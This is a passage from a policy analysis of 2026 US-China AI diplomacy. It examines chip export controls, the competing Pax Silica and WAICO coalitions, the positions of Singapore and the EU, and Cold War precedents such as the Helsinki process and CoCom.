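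The prediction has a practical problem because the risking route depends on intensive monitoring, and a political opening could close before the equipment for checking AI training is ready.

Recent history doesn't clearly support the theory either. The change of president in January 2025 was as large a shift as American politics normally produces, yet official talks on AI stayed frozen for more than a year afterwards. Chinese leaders may also have concluded that both American parties want to contain China, so an election would do little to change their expectations. Vaynman's result is an average over two centuries of mostly military agreements, and agreements are rare even in turbulent years. The result also doesn't cover whether governments keep the agreements they sign. Political upheaval can bring in a leader willing to negotiate, but it can also bring in one who abandons an existing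 agreement, as happened when the United States left the Iran deal three years after agreeing to it.

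## Where AI technology is splitting between rival blocs

While the United States and China work out what they can promise each other, other countries have to decide whose technology to use. The markets for American and Chinese chips are well on the way to separating, but each bloc still uses models from the other. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Layer | Who controls it | What still crosses | What stops the rest |
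|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and chipmaking | The United States and its partners; China for its own, weaker chips | Smuggled chips, and licensed sales that have barely begun | American export licences; Beijing's preference for Chinese chips |
| Computing services | Data-centre owners in many countries, most of them using American chips | Chinese companies rent chips abroad | The American rule of November 2026 |
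| Models | The developer of a closed model; nobody, once a developer has released the weights | Chinese open-weight models go out; American models' outputs come in through distillation | Company bans and government orders for closed models; very little for open ones |
| Standards | International bodies in which both countries sit | Most technical standards | Rival ideas about regulation |
| Applications | Each government, through access to its market | Many consumer and business apps | China's internet filters; security and purchasing rules elsewhere |

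### Chips and computing services

Hardware is easy to keep from a rival because it is physical and very few companies can make it. A government can restrict sales of the best chips with the cooperation of Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and a handful of others, and inspectors can count what leaves a factory. The rival also has to keep buying, since each generation of chips outperforms the last.

Washington does allow some chip sales to China. On 15 January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse export licenses for chips such as Nvidia's H200, and began to judge each application separately. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the exporter has to show that American customers have enough chips, have the exports tested by an independent American laboratory, and guard against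 unauthorised remote use. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* also reports that the total processing performance exported can't exceed half of what goes to customers in the United States.

The approvals reported around the May summit covered at most 750,000 chips, far fewer than Chinese companies had reportedly ordered, and sellers had delivered none of them by September.

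Some of the resistance came from China, where the government told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, Reuters reported in November 2025. Huawei designs the best known of these chips, and the Shanghai company SMIC makes them without ASML's most advanced machines, which the Dutch government has never let China buy. China still makes few AI chips, and they are weaker than Nvidia's, so relying on them is a real disadvantage. But software written for Nvidia's chips needs reworking before it runs on Huawei's, and once Chinese developers have done that work, they have less reason to return to Nvidia, even if the US government eases its export controls.

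A company that doesn't own advanced chips can still rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country, and Chinese laboratories have done so on a large scale. In guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or parent in China, wherever the chips are going. Legitimate data-centre operators could continue their existing work. However, a Malaysian company could still buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese customer.

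The US rule of November 2026 targets remote access to advanced AI chips. Exporters now need an American licence to send these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. They also need one for any data centre, wherever it is, that provides heavy computing power to companies based in China (Garekar, *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*, 2026). Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that knowing where a chip is installed was only half the question, and that Washington also had to know "who can use it from the other side of the world". The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), the same day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

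Rented chips seem to matter a great deal to Chinese developers. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot AI expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing power. Moonshot has an interest in making the rule look harsh to some audiences and futile to others, so the estimate is only a rough guide.

Even so, enforcement will be difficult. American officials are investigating whether Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, illegally diverted billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. If that many chips could be diverted, officials will find it even harder to track customers who rent computing time through intermediaries.

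### Why models leak across the line

People can download an open-weight model from another country as easily as any other file, and people around the world already run Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. It is hard to tell how many people use them. Developers can count downloads, but one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers, and few companies have to disclose which model their product uses.

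American capability moves the other way through distillation. A Chinese developer can train its model on a closed model's answers without having the weights, and its queries can look much like a busy customer's. A commentary in Caixin Global argues that distillation leaves almost no trace, so export controls can't contain capabilities. The claim about traces is a little too strong. On 25 April the State Department told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to a Claw Times summary of a Reuters report. American laboratories evidently think they can sometimes tell who is copying them, although it is much harder to undo the copying than to detect it.

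Developers of closed models, by contrast, can cut off access. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, where regulators would have to approve them first anyway. When the Commerce Department issued its order on Fable and Mythos in June, Anthropic very quickly suspended access for users in Europe and elsewhere, including those in countries allied with the United States.

The Caixin commentary concludes that AI hardware and infrastructure will split between rival blocs, while models will continue to cross between them. That fits the evidence from 2026, but governments could still restrict models further. Although they can't stop people downloading a model, they can forbid ministries, banks and contractors to use it, and large organisations mostly obey rules that auditors can check. Some people would evade such a ban, but it would still have some effect.

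China could also close the layer itself. The layer is porous largely because Chinese companies keep choosing to publish their models, and they could stop. Reuters reported in August, in an article carried by The Jerusalem Post, that Beijing was considering limiting overseas access to some leading Chinese models. Copies already released would stay in circulation but would soon be outdated.

Access to chips also limits how useful a free model is. A government that downloads Kimi still needs hardware to run it for millions of people, and for most countries that hardware is American. A country can therefore rely on both blocs, running a Chinese model on Nvidia chips in a data centre that Washington has licensed.

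### Standards and applications

The division is weakest in technical standards. American and Chinese experts both work on the joint AI committee of the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has an AI commission with members from both countries. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) told parliament that the country's digital minister is also a member.

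New standards may be less neutral. Helberg wants Singapore to shape the standard for "trusted" AI data centres. By "trusted" he partly means that a data centre controls who rents its chips, so a Chinese operator could hardly meet such a standard while serving its home market.

The split in AI applications follows older divisions between internet markets. China's internet filters kept out many American services long before chatbots existed. Elsewhere, governments mostly let people choose which applications they use, although some apply different rules to their own purchases. In September the European Commission proposed a preference for European suppliers in public contracts that would exclude Chinese firms, according to Euronews' *European Commission proposes an EU preference in public contracts* (2026). Washington's partners also mix suppliers more than Washington would like. Carnegie Endowment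 (2026) describes American concern about India's growing dependence on Chinese technology, and notes that the United Arab Emirates works with China on its AI capacity.

### Pax Silica

The American-led coalition, Pax Silica, began with a summit in Washington in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven original signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the Pax Silica Declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity.

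The Declaration, published with Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), is short and undemanding. It covers the whole AI stack, from minerals and energy to chips, models and applications. Its signatories "encourage", "support" and "seek" cooperation. They will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, and they favour cooperating to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". References to overcapacity and dumping leave little doubt that the target is China, though the text does not name it. The Declaration has no membership fee, no enforcement and no clause about joining other groups.

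The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published in full by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, requires even less. In it, governments favour light regulation and plan to "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack". They also want to advance trusted models, both open and closed, so the statement doesn't rule out open-weight models as such.

*Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, treats the Declaration mainly as a signal because it introduces no new semiconductor policy. Policies that affect where chips go, such as export controls, subsidies and mining agreements, were already in place. Washington added some practical benefits at a second summit in June 2026, when it committed $50 million in foreign aid and launched Pax Pass, a platform to speed the movement of valuable AI goods between members. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for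 Tech Supply Chains* (2026) lists Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands among the new signatories. The Netherlands is the most important because it is home to ASML.

The promise of access has turned out to be weak. In March, the Carnegie Endowment observed that Washington had not yet attached any licensing requirement to it. Eight months later, Singapore was on the list of five countries that need licences, even though it was a founding signatory of the Declaration. The list also included Indonesia and Brazil, which had joined the Chinese-led organisation.

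### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's coalition has a firmer legal basis. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental organisation based there. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as following the purposes of the UN Charter. UN secretary-general António Guterres attended the ceremony. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela.

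Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania soon followed, all signing on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026). By mid-August WAICO had 38 members, more than Pax Silica, though WAICO's members have far less of the world's chip industry.

The obligations of WAICO's members are unclear. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from an office that represents European standards bodies in China, notes that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance after its founding. A treaty can bind its members more tightly than a declaration can, but an organisation doesn't bind its members to much until it has working rules.

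The principle behind it is "digital sovereignty". A week after the signing, China published a position paper for a UN meeting on digital security, claiming that countries have the right to "independently choose their paths" in digital technology (quoted in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, 2026). This principle suits governments that resent American conditions. It would also make it awkward for Beijing to forbid members to buy from the United States or join Pax Silica, and there is no sign that Beijing has tried. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a sympathetic commentary, describes WAICO as open to all sovereign states.

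### The American demand to choose

Kazakhstan is the only country known to belong to both coalitions. It joined Pax Silica in June and helped found WAICO in July. The United States had a particular reason to be concerned about this, because Kazakhstan has large reserves of the minerals that chipmakers need, and China had already used its own near-monopoly in critical minerals to retaliate against American tariffs.

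On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling partners to pick a side. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," officials wrote. They said a country that signed the Declaration was making a commitment it could not combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They did not name China. An American official told Reuters anonymously that the message was "you can't have it both ways". A country that stayed in WAICO would be excluded from the American coalition.

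The draft letter asks for more than the signatories agreed to. It is addressed to all 35 countries that signed the statement on AI opportunity, but some of them never signed the Declaration whose obligations it describes. Those that did sign the Declaration accepted a non-binding text with no rule against other memberships. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, thinks the letter is meant to close that gap. The threat is fairly mild, because members who left would mainly lose access to shared investment projects. They would suffer far more if Washington also refused them chips, but Washington can refuse chips to any country, inside the coalition or out.

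The draft letter had no date, and Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it. According to the Caixin Global commentary, Singapore received it in August, after American assurances in May that joining did not mean choosing sides. No official source has confirmed this. When members of Singapore's parliament asked about both coalitions on 9 September, the government did not mention a letter in its answer.

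Washington may not need one. Italy signed the Declaration some weeks later than planned, after friction over its part in Shanghai's World AI Conference, according to Decode39's *Italy signs the Pax Silica Declaration*. If just taking part in a conference was enough to cause a delay, a close American ally could expect a much stronger reaction to joining WAICO.

### Singapore

Singapore has tried hardest to keep both options open. When it joined Pax Silica in December 2025, MDDI (2025) was careful to call the Declaration non-binding. In September 2026 the ministry said Singapore was considering an invitation to join WAICO, and that it saw little point in comparing such initiatives one by one. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations has not adopted a position on either coalition, but four other members (Indonesia, Laos, Brunei and Vietnam) had already joined WAICO by then.

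Singapore's policy differs across the layers of AI technology. On chips, the government has largely accommodated Washington. After the November rule, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore use advanced chips. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* (2026) reported that Josephine Teo, the digital minister, promised to seek "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. Helberg responded with warm praise two weeks later but did not take Singapore off the list.

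Singapore's policy is to use AI models and applications from all sides. At the end of a four-day visit to China on 21 November, Wong said that firms should be able to test, use and develop American, Chinese and other technology in Singapore (Yew, 2026, *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*). Singapore and China also agreed to work together more closely on AI.

MDDI (2026) told parliament in July that most users in Singapore did not need the very best models, and that the country would deal with several providers in case it lost access to one. The June order on Fable and Mythos had strengthened the case for doing so. A small country can use several providers as long as models still cross between blocs. It has no comparable option for chips, which is presumably why Singapore gives way on those.

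### The European Union

The EU joined Pax Silica with many reservations. Agence Europe's *Semiconductors* reported that in late March France refused to let the European Commission open negotiations. France wanted to know what say member states would have and how the coalition fitted with the G7, and some governments feared that Washington would use the coalition to divide them. The Commission then said it understood that the Declaration would not be legally binding and would leave the EU's export controls, investment screening and freedom to regulate unchanged, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. It also planned to ask Washington to confirm that Europe would get advanced chips without export restrictions.

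Anthropic cut off European users on 12 June, days after member states were due to give final approval for the Pax Silica Declaration. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replied that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", and said the episode showed the need for technological sovereignty (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). The Commission still signed the Declaration on 25 June. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to EU sovereignty, alongside a new law to strengthen the bloc's chip supply.

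Those two aims would conflict if Washington insisted on a choice. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Reuters that European partners worried about relying too heavily on Anthropic and OpenAI, because the United States could later use that reliance as an economic weapon (The Jerusalem Post carried the interview). But Euronews' *US vs China* (2026) describes an EU that wants to depend less on both countries and still lacks the chips, infrastructure and models to compete with either.

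Europe's strongest source of leverage is ASML, since neither the United States nor China can get the most advanced chips without the company's machines. The Caixin commentary argues that Europe is giving Washington this advantage for almost nothing. That isn't quite true legally, because the EU kept its export controls out of the deal. In practice, though, the Dutch government has restricted sales to China for years under American pressure, and Europe has never threatened to withhold machines to get better terms from Washington.

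### Whether either coalition is a bloc

A technology bloc has to build on one stack and press its members not to use the other. WAICO does neither. Its members have no common stack, and exporters can still ship advanced American chips to two of them, Brazil and Indonesia, with a US licence. Some members, such as Russia and Iran, have little access to American technology because of American restrictions, not any Chinese rule.

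Pax Silica comes closer to being a technology bloc. Its members include most of the countries that make advanced chips and the machines used to produce them. The United States, its leading member, is drafting an ultimatum. If Washington sent it and expelled Kazakhstan, members would face real pressure. But members can still use Chinese models, and many of their companies do. Pax Silica also falls well short of CoCom, the Cold War export-control committee, because the EU explicitly reserved the right to run its own export controls.

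American export licensing divides the world more than either coalition does, because it has the force of law and suppliers obey it. But the division can run through a single country, because under the November rule two data centres in Singapore can fall on opposite sides depending on whether their customers are in China.

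## How formal talks could widen or narrow the split

The division of AI technology predates formal talks. The United States imposed its first sweeping chip controls in October 2022, nineteen months before American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risk. But to reach an agreement on AI, negotiators would have to decide whose chips count towards a limit and whose tests are valid. Those decisions could push other countries towards either the American or the Chinese technology stack, or make it easier for them to use both.

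### How talks could widen the split

The most direct danger is that only the United States and China negotiate. If they agreed to declare every large data centre, including those in Malaysia, Brazil or the Emirates, each would have to answer for its partners too, and would want to know which countries those were. A country that buys American chips and rents them to Chinese companies would be awkward for both. It would come under pressure to pick a side under terms it had no part in writing, and would rank below the two powers much as most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty rank below the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. This pressure would be less effective against a country that has something both powers need, as the Netherlands does. The two governments could avoid creating it by making promises only about their own companies. A sign of such pressure would be an American or Chinese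 official telling a third country to drop a supplier because of a commitment made in the talks.

Setting a limit for each stack could also give each power a reason to keep its technology separate. For example, a treaty might cap the American and Chinese stacks at the equivalent of 10 million H100 chips each. If both were at the cap and a country replaced half a million H100s with equally powerful Huawei chips, the American total would fall to 9.5 million and the Chinese total would rise to 10.5 million, breaking the treaty. Beijing would have to turn the customer away or scrap chips elsewhere, and Washington would have a legal argument for making the customer stay. A common ceiling on training runs, like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, avoids this problem because it applies regardless of whose chips are used. If negotiators started arguing over which side a third country's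 chips belonged to, that would suggest the talks were widening the split.

A government that expects to be asked for a concession at a summit may also impose a new control beforehand so that it has one to give. This does little harm if it then trades the control away, but many controls will outlast the meeting because they gain supporters at home and officials need something in return for lifting them. Meanwhile, the other country starts to replace whatever it might lose. Zhang (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, describes this as the paradox of "weaponised interdependence", in which each act of coercion makes the target less dependent and the next act weaker. If a government imposes a control shortly before a meeting and then offers to lift it, that would be evidence that it wanted a bargaining chip. A government that never offers to lift the control probably wanted it for its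 own sake.

Governments also gain an advantage in talks by arriving with a finished text and many signatories. MacCarthy and Schonander mention an idea from the 2026 G7 meeting for an American-led coalition to shape AI rules, and want both it and China's WAICO kept separate from the bilateral talks. A coalition writes rules to suit its members, and outsiders may be unable to follow them. Zhang warns that companies may eventually have to comply with two sets of standards and governance rules.

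Market forces may not prevent AI from splitting into separate technology blocs. The commentary in Caixin Global points out that governments have divided the internet with filters and data laws but have never split the underlying network, because a network is worth more the more people it reaches. An AI data centre gains much less from being compatible with one on the other side of the world. Rules agreed in formal talks would do less damage if any careful company could satisfy them, wherever it was based. If companies were building two versions of one product to earn two certificates, that would show the rules did not meet this condition.

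### How talks could narrow it

Many governments can't test a frontier model themselves, so they have little basis for judging it except its country of origin. If American and Chinese specialists agreed on how to measure whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, a ministry in Indonesia could apply the same test to both countries' models and buy the cheaper one that passed. A shared definition of an AI incident would help to a lesser extent by letting a third country report the same event to both powers. Neither agreement would remove a ban based on fear of espionage or on trade policy. If a regulator in a third country accepted results from the same test for both American and Chinese models, that would be good evidence that shared testing was working.

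Reassurance might weaken the case for separation. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) want the United States to persuade China's leaders that it does not intend to use AI to undermine Communist Party rule. If Chinese leaders thought it did intend this, they might gather their AI industry around one national champion, target the chip supply chain or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan. Brundage and Werner also think China could build a data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States, which could power roughly 5 to 10 million H100s, though China would struggle to find that many chips.

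Reassurance is only words, however, and the next president can withdraw it. It also does not address China's wish for a chip industry that no foreign government can shut down. If Beijing did feel reassured, it might drop its instruction that new state-funded data centres use only Chinese AI chips.

Verification could bring the two technology stacks closer together or keep them separate, depending on how engineers design it. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) compare ways to make a security processor that rival governments would trust. The governments could adapt an existing design, but they would worry about hidden weaknesses like the one some people suspect the US National Security Agency planted in the encryption standard Dual_EC_DRBG. They could instead design a new processor together and justify every choice to each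 other, which would put the same component in American and Chinese chips.

If they could not cooperate even that far, each could supply its own processor. Every device would then carry both and shut down if their outputs disagreed. This needs much less trust, but Aarne and Petrie say it works best with only two blocs, and each bloc would have to keep designing and making its own processor. The arrangement therefore assumes that the split will continue. It would still be useful to third countries, which could trust the device as long as they did not think the two powers were colluding. A single published specification, rather than two national ones, would be a sign that the split was narrowing.

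A deal that reopened trade would narrow the split most directly. If Chinese laboratories could buy Nvidia's chips in large numbers, their engineers would keep writing software for those chips and Huawei would lose customers. The effect would be small if Beijing discouraged the purchases, or if Chinese companies expected Washington to cut them off again and kept a domestic supplier as a backup. Export licences are therefore poor evidence that trade has reopened; deliveries are better evidence, and repeat orders from companies that could have bought Chinese chips would be better still.

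Talks may also have no effect on the split. In Washington, the Commerce Department writes the chip rules and the Treasury leads the dialogue, and each could continue its work for years without affecting the other's. Chip rules that bore no relation to the talks in timing or content would fit this explanation. But if the rules and the talks are separate only because both governments prefer it, as MacCarthy and Schonander recommend, either government could link them again whenever it wanted something.

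### The force talks and the Helsinki process

In the 1970s, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, negotiated over European security in two forums with opposite rules. The Vienna talks on reducing forces in central Europe were only for alliance members. They began on 30 October 1973 with twelve NATO countries and seven from the Warsaw Pact. *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) explains that Moscow agreed to them in exchange for Western attendance at a much broader conference, which had opened in Helsinki that July. President Nixon's administration also needed the talks as an argument against senators who wanted to bring American troops home.

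France refused to join the Vienna talks. In August 1971 its ambassador in Washington, Charles Lucet, told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that NATO decisions could not commit France, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. A briefing paper for their meeting recorded that the French opposed "bloc to bloc negotiations". France had its own defence policy and did not want an alliance to negotiate for it. Brady's account suggests that this concern was justified, since she writes that the format "assured U.S. influence". But France does not seem to have suffered for its refusal. Kissinger told Lucet that Washington would not protest if France stayed away from a NATO meeting on the subject, though a smaller ally might have had less freedom.

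The Vienna talks are also the closest historical parallel to a limit on each stack. NATO wanted a ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops for each alliance, which the alliance could divide among its members as it liked. The Warsaw Pact wanted a ceiling for each country, largely to hold down the West German army, which supplied almost half of NATO's troops in the area. If Belgium had cut its army, national ceilings would have prevented its allies from making up the difference. NATO's plan would have let them do so, making the alliance more important relative to its member countries.

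Neither kind of ceiling came into force, because the two sides could not agree on how many troops the Warsaw Pact had. The Pact said it had 805,000 ground troops in the area in 1976, so it would have to withdraw 105,000. The West estimated that it had over 150,000 more and would have to withdraw more than 260,000. The West counted everyone in an army uniform, while the East counted only people doing jobs it considered army work, which Brady thinks may explain the gap. The talks ended in 1989 without an agreement.

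The Helsinki meeting opened the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). Its 34 participants included both German states and neutral countries such as Finland and Switzerland. They had agreed on the rules a month earlier, in the CSCE's *Final Recommendation of the Helsinki Consultations* (1973). Under these rules, all took part "in conditions of full equality", the conference was to take place "outside military alliances", and any participant could block a decision. Committee chairs changed daily in French alphabetical order, starting from a letter drawn by lot, so Malta was as likely to preside as the Soviet Union. The agenda included obstacles to trade, access to new technology, and advance notice of military manoeuvres.

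These rules gave the alliances' smaller members a chance to speak for themselves, though they didn't dissolve the alliances. French officials valued that chance. In a conversation published in *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XXXIX*, an American diplomatic record, the French view was that Poles, Romanians, Czechs and Hungarians wanted to "shake off the tutelage" they lived under. In the Final Act of 1975, the participants agreed to announce large manoeuvres in advance. By 1981, Brady saw political interest moving from Vienna to a French proposal for a new conference under the Helsinki process. That conference met in Stockholm, and in 1986 its participants agreed to inspections of military activities, which none of them could refuse.

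Talks between blocs can also succeed. When governments planned new talks on conventional forces in the late 1980s, the United States and other Western powers insisted on leaving out the twelve neutral countries. France accepted this in 1987 on the condition that the talks came under the authority of the wider conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *French Stall New European Arms Talks*. The talks produced the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in November 1990, which set equal limits, including 20,000 tanks each, for two groups of states that matched the alliances. Because this negotiation between blocs succeeded, the format alone can't explain why the earlier Vienna talks failed. Mikhail Gorbachev's willingness to make large, unequal cuts better explains the different outcomes.

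The treaty set a shared quota of tanks for each bloc, but this did not keep the Warsaw Pact together. Its members wanted to leave, and it dissolved in July 1991, eight months after the signing and before the treaty had taken effect. The treaty text still divided countries into the two groups. Governments later negotiated a version with limits for each country, but it never came into force. On this evidence, limits set for each AI stack would not keep countries in a bloc against their will, but they could be very hard to rewrite after the blocs had changed.

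### The technology embargo under détente

The Western technology embargo appears to have shrunk only slightly during détente, the easing of tension between Washington and Moscow in the 1970s, which is some evidence against the idea that talks narrow this kind of split. CoCom, the committee that ran the embargo, worked in secret, but *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) gives an estimate of the number of items on its list. The list had 156 items in September 1969, two months before the SALT arms talks opened, and 149 in March 1976, after a missile agreement, a declaration of principles and the Helsinki Final Act.

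Exceptions grew much faster. CoCom's members approved one-off sales of listed goods worth $11 million in 1967 and $214 million in 1977, about an elevenfold rise after inflation. In 1977 they rejected only 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. American companies were also the main source of requests, probably because they made the best computers. The division therefore remained official policy while trade across it grew.

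Washington also had a longer list of its own. In the winter of 1971 to 1972, the Commerce Department tried to drop 474 items that the United States controlled and its allies did not. Pentagon officials resisted, according to the historian Frank Cain, although the items were of little security interest and the East already made them or bought them from American allies. Nixon was about to visit Beijing and Moscow, and part of his government wanted to loosen controls just before the summits rather than tighten them to gain leverage.

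The embargo on China loosened further. In 1969 CoCom had introduced tougher licensing for 42 items sold to China. Gong (2025), in *Computers for China*, traces how Japan, Britain and France, which all wanted to sell there, worked to have such restrictions removed. Nixon lifted the total American embargo in April 1971. By March 1975, CoCom had dropped the tougher treatment for every item except computers. In 1972, when the Japanese government wanted Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka to take some computers to China as souvenirs, CoCom had not approved even those.

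Gong's account is somewhat encouraging for people worried about coalitions, since the committee that enforced the division became the place where its members agreed to relax it. But they relaxed it because of a political opening and competition between sellers, at a time when the United States and China were not negotiating arms limits. Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, adds that the Nixon administration used trade with China mainly to encourage its break with the Soviet Union.

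Pressure on allies had worked poorly before détente. In November 1962 the United States got NATO to embargo large steel pipe, hoping to stop a Soviet oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. West Germany made its companies cancel their contracts, but Britain ignored the embargo. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the pipeline was only a year late and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe industry, much as one would expect from Zhang's paradox. Arms control continued despite the embargo, and Washington and Moscow agreed on the hotline seven months after NATO adopted it.

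A single event could also damage talks and trade at once. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter stopped grain sales, shelved new licences for sensitive exports and gave up seeking Senate approval for SALT II. The invasion caused both the tighter embargo and the failure of arms control, although their timing alone might suggest that one caused the other.

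Controls eased again under Gorbachev, even after the discovery that a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian company had illegally sold the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarines. None of the arms treaties ended CoCom, which lasted until 1994, three years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

This is very little evidence. The Vienna and Helsinki forums differed in membership, voting rules and subject, and Vienna took on the harder task of cutting armies. Nor were they independent of each other, since the US State Department records that Nixon and Brezhnev agreed to both after their summit in May 1972. The economic starting point was also different. Marks notes that the Soviet Union had kept its trade with the West small by choice, whereas the United States and China traded $690.6 billion in goods in 2022. Détente let a little technology past an existing embargo, while American and Chinese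 officials are separating industries that developed together. At most, the Cold War shows that arms talks and a technology embargo can coexist for decades, and that the embargo can let more technology through without ending.

### Meetings and controls in 2026

The events of 2026 can be set side by side, though nobody should read cause into the order.

| 2026 | Talks and coalitions | Technology rules |
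|---|---|---|
| 15 January | | Washington eases its review of H200 chip sales to China |
| Late April | | Beijing blocks Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore |
| 30 April | | Washington tightens its rules on electronics-testing laboratories in China |
| 13–15 May | Beijing summit | Washington reportedly approves some H200 sales around this time |
| 31 May | | Washington confirms that exporters need a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies abroad |
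| 12 June | | Washington restricts foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos |
| 25 June | The EU signs the Pax Silica Declaration | |
| 6–7 July | UN dialogue in Geneva | |
| 16 July | 29 countries found WAICO | |
| 14 August | Reuters reports an American draft letter telling partners to choose | |
| 20–25 September | New York talks and Washington summit | |
| November | Shenzhen summit on the 19th | US rule on remote access to chips, in force on the 19th |

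Both governments made restrictive moves just before the Beijing summit, which Zhang interprets as "laying down markers". The United States did so again before Shenzhen. Two of the four American tightenings in the table came in the three weeks before a summit, but this could be chance. Those weeks covered almost a fifth of the year to early December, so if four rules were issued at random, at least two would fall in them about one time in six. If the State Department's April warnings to foreign governments about distillation count as a fifth tightening, the probability of a result like this by chance falls to about one in twenty. Because the result changes so much with one debatable event, it is weak evidence of a pattern.

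The meetings themselves are better evidence. If Washington had issued the November rule to gain leverage, it should have offered in Shenzhen to suspend it, but there is no public sign that it did. The rule took effect on the day of the summit. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) likewise reported the military understanding alongside tougher American restrictions on Chinese companies. In September the Americans had kept chip controls out of the New York discussion. Washington seems to have wanted these controls whether or not it was talking to Beijing.

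The coalitions grew most between May, when the two presidents promised a dialogue, and September, when it began. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a separate dialogue on 23 July, describes the trend in its title. But no American or Chinese official is known to have told a third country to align because of anything agreed in the bilateral talks. The State Department's draft letter instead cited conflicts between memberships. The American push for "trusted" data centres comes closest to one coalition writing rules that the other can't follow, and it didn't depend on the talks either.

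The split shows little sign of narrowing. The new dialogue is supposed to cover how each country tests models before release, which could lead to shared tests, but the two governments have not even defined what counts as an incident. No joint hardware standard exists. Sellers had delivered none of the approved H200 chips by September, and Beijing still favoured Chinese ones. DeepSeek's V4 model, released on 24 April, is reportedly closely integrated with chips from the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon.

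So far, talks and technological separation seem to have proceeded independently, though they have occasionally shared a cause. The clearest example is alarm about Mythos, which contributed to both the return to talks in May and the June restrictions on foreign users. A negotiation over limits would have to decide whose chips count toward them and who is responsible for third countries, and those decisions could quickly link the two processes.

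### Forums with more members

If the danger lies in a two-power format, a larger forum is the obvious alternative. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). A UN scientific panel warned that safeguards were failing to keep up with AI's capabilities. Its 40 experts had completed their assessment in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

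The UN's AI dialogue has the wide membership of the Helsinki process, but it doesn't give small states a veto. They had influence at Helsinki because every government had to agree on the text. The UN General Assembly set up the AI dialogue as a platform for discussion, and it will next meet in New York in May 2027, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Small states can speak there, but they have no draft to block. Trump opposes global control of AI, so the United States, which has the most capable models, is unlikely to let the dialogue do more.

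Rivalry can also enter a universal forum. Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, told the meeting that countries had a right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). He also invited participants to that month's AI conference in Shanghai. Ten days later, China founded WAICO in that city on the same principle of free choice, which also let China criticize Washington.

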